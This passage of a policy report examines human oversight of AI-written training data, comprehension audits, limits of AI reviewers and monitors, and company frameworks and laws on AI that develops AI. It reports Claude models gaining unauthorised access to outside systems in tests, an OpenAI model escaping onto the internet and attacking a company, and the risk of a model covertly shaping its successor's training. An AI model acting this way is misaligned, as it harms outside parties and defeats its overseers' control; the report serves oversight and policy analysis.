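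Nobody has tried comprehension audits at an AI company yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with two outside auditors and at least 22 audits. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the company's, not counting training and access to internal systems. Failing an audit would have no binding consequences. Both auditors would grade each meeting separately, and one measure of success is that they agree at least 90% of the time.

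The pilot would show whether the audits are practical and consistent, but not necessarily whether they work. If the auditors found few gaps, either the staff understood their work well or the audits missed them. Nuclear operators take comparable exams, but those test knowledge of systems that engineers understand much better. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand them, but doesn't specify how well.

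### Whether AI review can replace human understanding

An AI company could instead have models check the data, the code and the experiments. Bodkin and colleagues support this as an additional safeguard, but argue that it can't replace human understanding:

1. A person's approval means something only if that person understands the work.
2. People are losing this understanding, because AI produces more than they can review.
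3. AI review could replace it only if there were strong evidence that AI review is adequate.
4. No such evidence exists.

They conclude that companies have to preserve human understanding until someone makes a strong case that development is safe without it.

There is some evidence that people are losing track of the work. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues studied code from 224 organisations with public AI projects. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate for code with signs of AI use and to 46% for other code, so the total number of comments may have changed little. Public projects may differ from the leading companies, though, and fewer comments per line don't prove that reviewers understand less.

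The evidence for AI review is also limited. AISI says that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that their limits are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

People can't read data as fast as the loop generates it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and the search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. At a minute per transcript, one person would have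 needed about 4,000 working years to read them all. If each incident were in a single transcript, people would have had to read a random sample of more than half the collection for a 95% chance of finding even one.

The same investigation shows why automated review needs checking. An AI agent used in an earlier search had missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR for an outside review.

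The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because it requires evidence for AI review that nobody has provided for human review. Engineers at Anthropic, for example, missed bugs that the company's automated reviewer would have caught. But people's mistakes don't show that an AI reviewer is good enough to work alone, and a reviewer that resembles the model it checks may overlook the same problems.

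Comprehension audits partly avoid the problem of speed, because people need to understand how a loop works, not read everything it makes. Automated checks still have to cover most of the data. Suppose an AI reviewer reads a million items, 250 of which are faulty. If it catches 80% of the faulty items, it misses 50, but if it can't recognise that kind of fault, it misses all 250.

People can test the reviewer by planting faults, just as they can test human readers. Bodkin and colleagues cite a similar proposal to have an AI sabotage experiments to test whether the oversight system detects it. Such tests can show that a reviewer is too weak to rely on, but a good result is evidence only about the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

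## Company commitments and laws on AI that develops AI

Most of the checks in the previous section are voluntary. Developers are bound by their published safety frameworks and by a few laws, which mostly require disclosure. Neither the frameworks nor the laws require a person to approve the training data that an agent writes.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each set a level of automation at which the company commits to taking extra precautions. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

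| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | In version 3.0: AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI at a comparable cost |
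| Measurement | The trend in overall capabilities, and a judgement about AI's part in it | Automated tests, deeper studies where needed, and judgement | Tests throughout a model's life, and internal judgement |
| What it triggers | Planned safeguards, and outside review if the public risk report is heavily redacted | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety case, meaning a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
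| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal group. The board can reverse the decision | A corporate governance body |

All three thresholds concern AI research as a whole. In principle, an agent could plan and write all of a model's training data without crossing any of them, as long as people still did enough of the other work and progress didn't speed up too much.

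Anthropic defines doubling the pace as making two years of progress in one year. For example, if computing power and algorithms each used to improve threefold a year, the combined gain was ninefold a year. At double the pace, it would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, a year. Anthropic also has to find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

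In July, Anthropic said the threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress at its old rate, even if progress would have slowed to half that rate without AI, because progress would not have accelerated. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's October estimate was close to the threshold, with uncertainty on both sides, so deciding whether it has been met may require judgement.

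As one safeguard for this level, Anthropic plans to keep complete logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for training data that conflicts with its public document on how its models should behave. This could catch openly harmful examples, but probably not a preference hidden in lists of numbers.

Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could carry out catastrophic sabotage. Its main near-term example is a model used so widely inside an AI company that it could manipulate how its successors are trained. An agent that writes a successor's training data has that opportunity, even if it doesn't speed up research. For this threshold, Anthropic promises that its public risk reports will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the remaining risk.

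One of the two tests for OpenAI's Critical level is whether a new generation of models takes about four weeks to develop, "sustainably for several months". If "several" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before the test was met. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company hasn't said how such an agent would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. The critique adds that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities but not its capacity for self-improvement.

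Google DeepMind's April update to its Frontier Safety Framework merged the sections on misalignment and machine learning research, and added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" to spot risks sooner. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but finds the section on governance thin and outside accountability limited. Since version 3.0, the company has extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities, according to its announcement, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. This matters when models generate training data for other models, because a company may never release the model it uses as a teacher.

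### Anthropic's February rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy or keep a model only if the model was far enough below the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. This rule applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic replaced it on February 24, 2026. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

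Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that has crossed the research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither condition covers a close race in which one rival's safeguards are weak or unknown, which is probably the most likely situation. An April update made clear that Anthropic may also pause in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

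The rewrite also removed a lower research threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the main risks from misaligned models. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

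In return, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The report must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the report if the company justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks that other developers already create.

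### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

No company has announced that a model has reached its highest threshold for self-improvement, but OpenAI has faced this question about its highest cybersecurity threshold, called Critical. In July 2026, one of its models escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also includes the view that reaching Critical might require a more severe attack, one that gains control of a computer's operating system.

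In August, OpenAI found that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to both events by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and putting its largest planned training run on hold. Smaller runs continued, as did work on Astra that met stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

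So a threshold that is supposed to "halt further development" led to a partial pause. This is consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. But OpenAI itself decides when the safeguards are good enough, and it would also decide this for a model that reached the Critical level for self-improvement.

OpenAI has since proposed a check that would apply much earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A requirement at that point would suit data loops better than a review before release. OpenAI is still working out the rules.

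### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can use most of what it learns once pretraining starts.

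The 14-day wait also probably slows research only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the old one. During the wait, they do 14 days' worth of work instead of the 21 they would have done with the new model. Once they can use it, they make up the missing seven in less than five days. The main benefit of such a wait is that it gives people time to test a model before it influences the next one. For a data loop, that benefit depends on whether Anthropic counts writing training data as capabilities research.

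### What the laws would reveal about one model

Suppose a large company releases an assistant whose training data includes a million examples that one of the company's unreleased models planned and wrote. People read only a small sample of those examples. Three laws could require the company to disclose something about this.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and includes a section on synthetic data. Providers must state whether they used AI-generated data, what type it was (such as text or images), and which models on the market produced it. The template also asks for information about any other models that generated the data, including the provider's own unreleased ones. The duty has applied to new models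 since August 2, 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026.

California's AB 2013 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems offered to people in California, with a few exceptions, and requires companies to provide a high-level summary of their training datasets. They must disclose whether they used "synthetic data generation", but don't have to explain why. The law defines the term as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A company could argue that this definition doesn't cover examples that an agent invented to fix a weakness in a model, since they weren't modelled on any seed data.

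SB 53, another California law in force since January 1, 2026, is the only one of the three that directly addresses internal use. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

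| Law | What the public would learn | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That AI wrote some of the data, what type of data it was, and something about the model that wrote it | On request, also how the company obtained, selected and filtered the data |
| AB 2013 | Probably that the company used synthetic data, and perhaps why | The law requires no separate report |
| SB 53 | How the company says it manages catastrophic risk from internal use | A confidential summary of its assessments of that risk |

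None of these disclosures has to include the agent's plan, its system prompt or the number of examples that people read. The public might not learn that an agent, rather than a person, decided what data to make. The most useful item is the EU's question about the generating model, because hidden traits pass much more easily between models that share a starting point. But the answer helps only if the company explains what its unreleased model was built from.

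SB 53 also has gaps. Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A dataset that made the assistant less accurate or taught it to cheat on tests would usually not cause that much harm. A very capable model could also stay below the computing threshold if its developer found more efficient ways to train it.

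SB 53 gives company promises some legal force, since a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, the company can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The binding document may also differ from the better-known one. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI's framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

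### Proposals for thresholds and shared principles

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* addresses the lack of agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. The institute, a nonprofit, is working with developers, evaluators and government bodies on thresholds and procedures for responding when a system crosses one. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

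Rules based on how a data loop is configured could apply before the loop noticeably speeds up research. For instance, a loop might need stronger safeguards if each student model becomes the next teacher, or if the agent can change its own evaluator. Regulators could check these facts more easily than estimate how much AI has accelerated a company's progress.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed a stricter rule in Beijing in March 2024. Under it, an AI system could make copies of itself or improve itself only with "explicit human approval and assistance". Improvement here includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. GPT-4o teaching a much weaker student in DataEnvGym would not break this rule. The Self runs in RSI-Env probably would, since a program accepted each new version without human approval.

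The company in the example might comply with very little effort. If a manager approved the whole run at the start, that could count as explicit approval, although nobody had seen the plan or the data. Requiring approval for each new checkpoint would be stricter, and the approval would mean more if someone had to show that they understood the work, as in a comprehension audit.

Britain's proposal is broader. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In the example, independent checks would add the most to current laws, if the checkers could see the loop's records. These are general principles, and they don't specify who would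 do the checks or what a company would have to show the checkers.

### The case against firm limits

Critics of firm limits can point out that companies still disagree about what counts as self-improvement. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, notes that developers have for years used older models to write code for newer ones. A ban on any AI help would outlaw this normal practice, and a ban on only fully autonomous improvement might take effect too late. This is a good argument against a single limit on "self-improvement", but a weaker one against rules about specific decisions, such as who approves a checkpoint.

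A rule that applied whenever a model wrote training data would also cover ordinary synthetic data, such as the data generated for Self-Instruct in 2022 or the artificial records a hospital creates to protect its patients' privacy. The paperwork would burden small developers most, and they pose the least risk. Exempting models below a certain size would solve much of this problem, but it would also exempt nearly all the student models in the published experiments. Lawmakers could instead reserve the strictest duties for loops in which the student is about as capable as its teacher and goes on to build the next model.

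Anthropic attributes its February rewrite to competition. It argues that if one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. A related clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

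This argument counts against relying on each company's promises, but much less against rules that bind all of them. Both companies accept that. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably to have third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI has also proposed that all labs show their safeguards are adequate before passing a series of shared limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal doesn't specify the limits or how labs would pass the checks.

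The pauses of 2026 show that a company can restrain itself unilaterally despite competition. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks, both without knowing whether rivals would do the same. But each company decided how long its pause would last and what work could continue, and neither needed outside approval to resume training.
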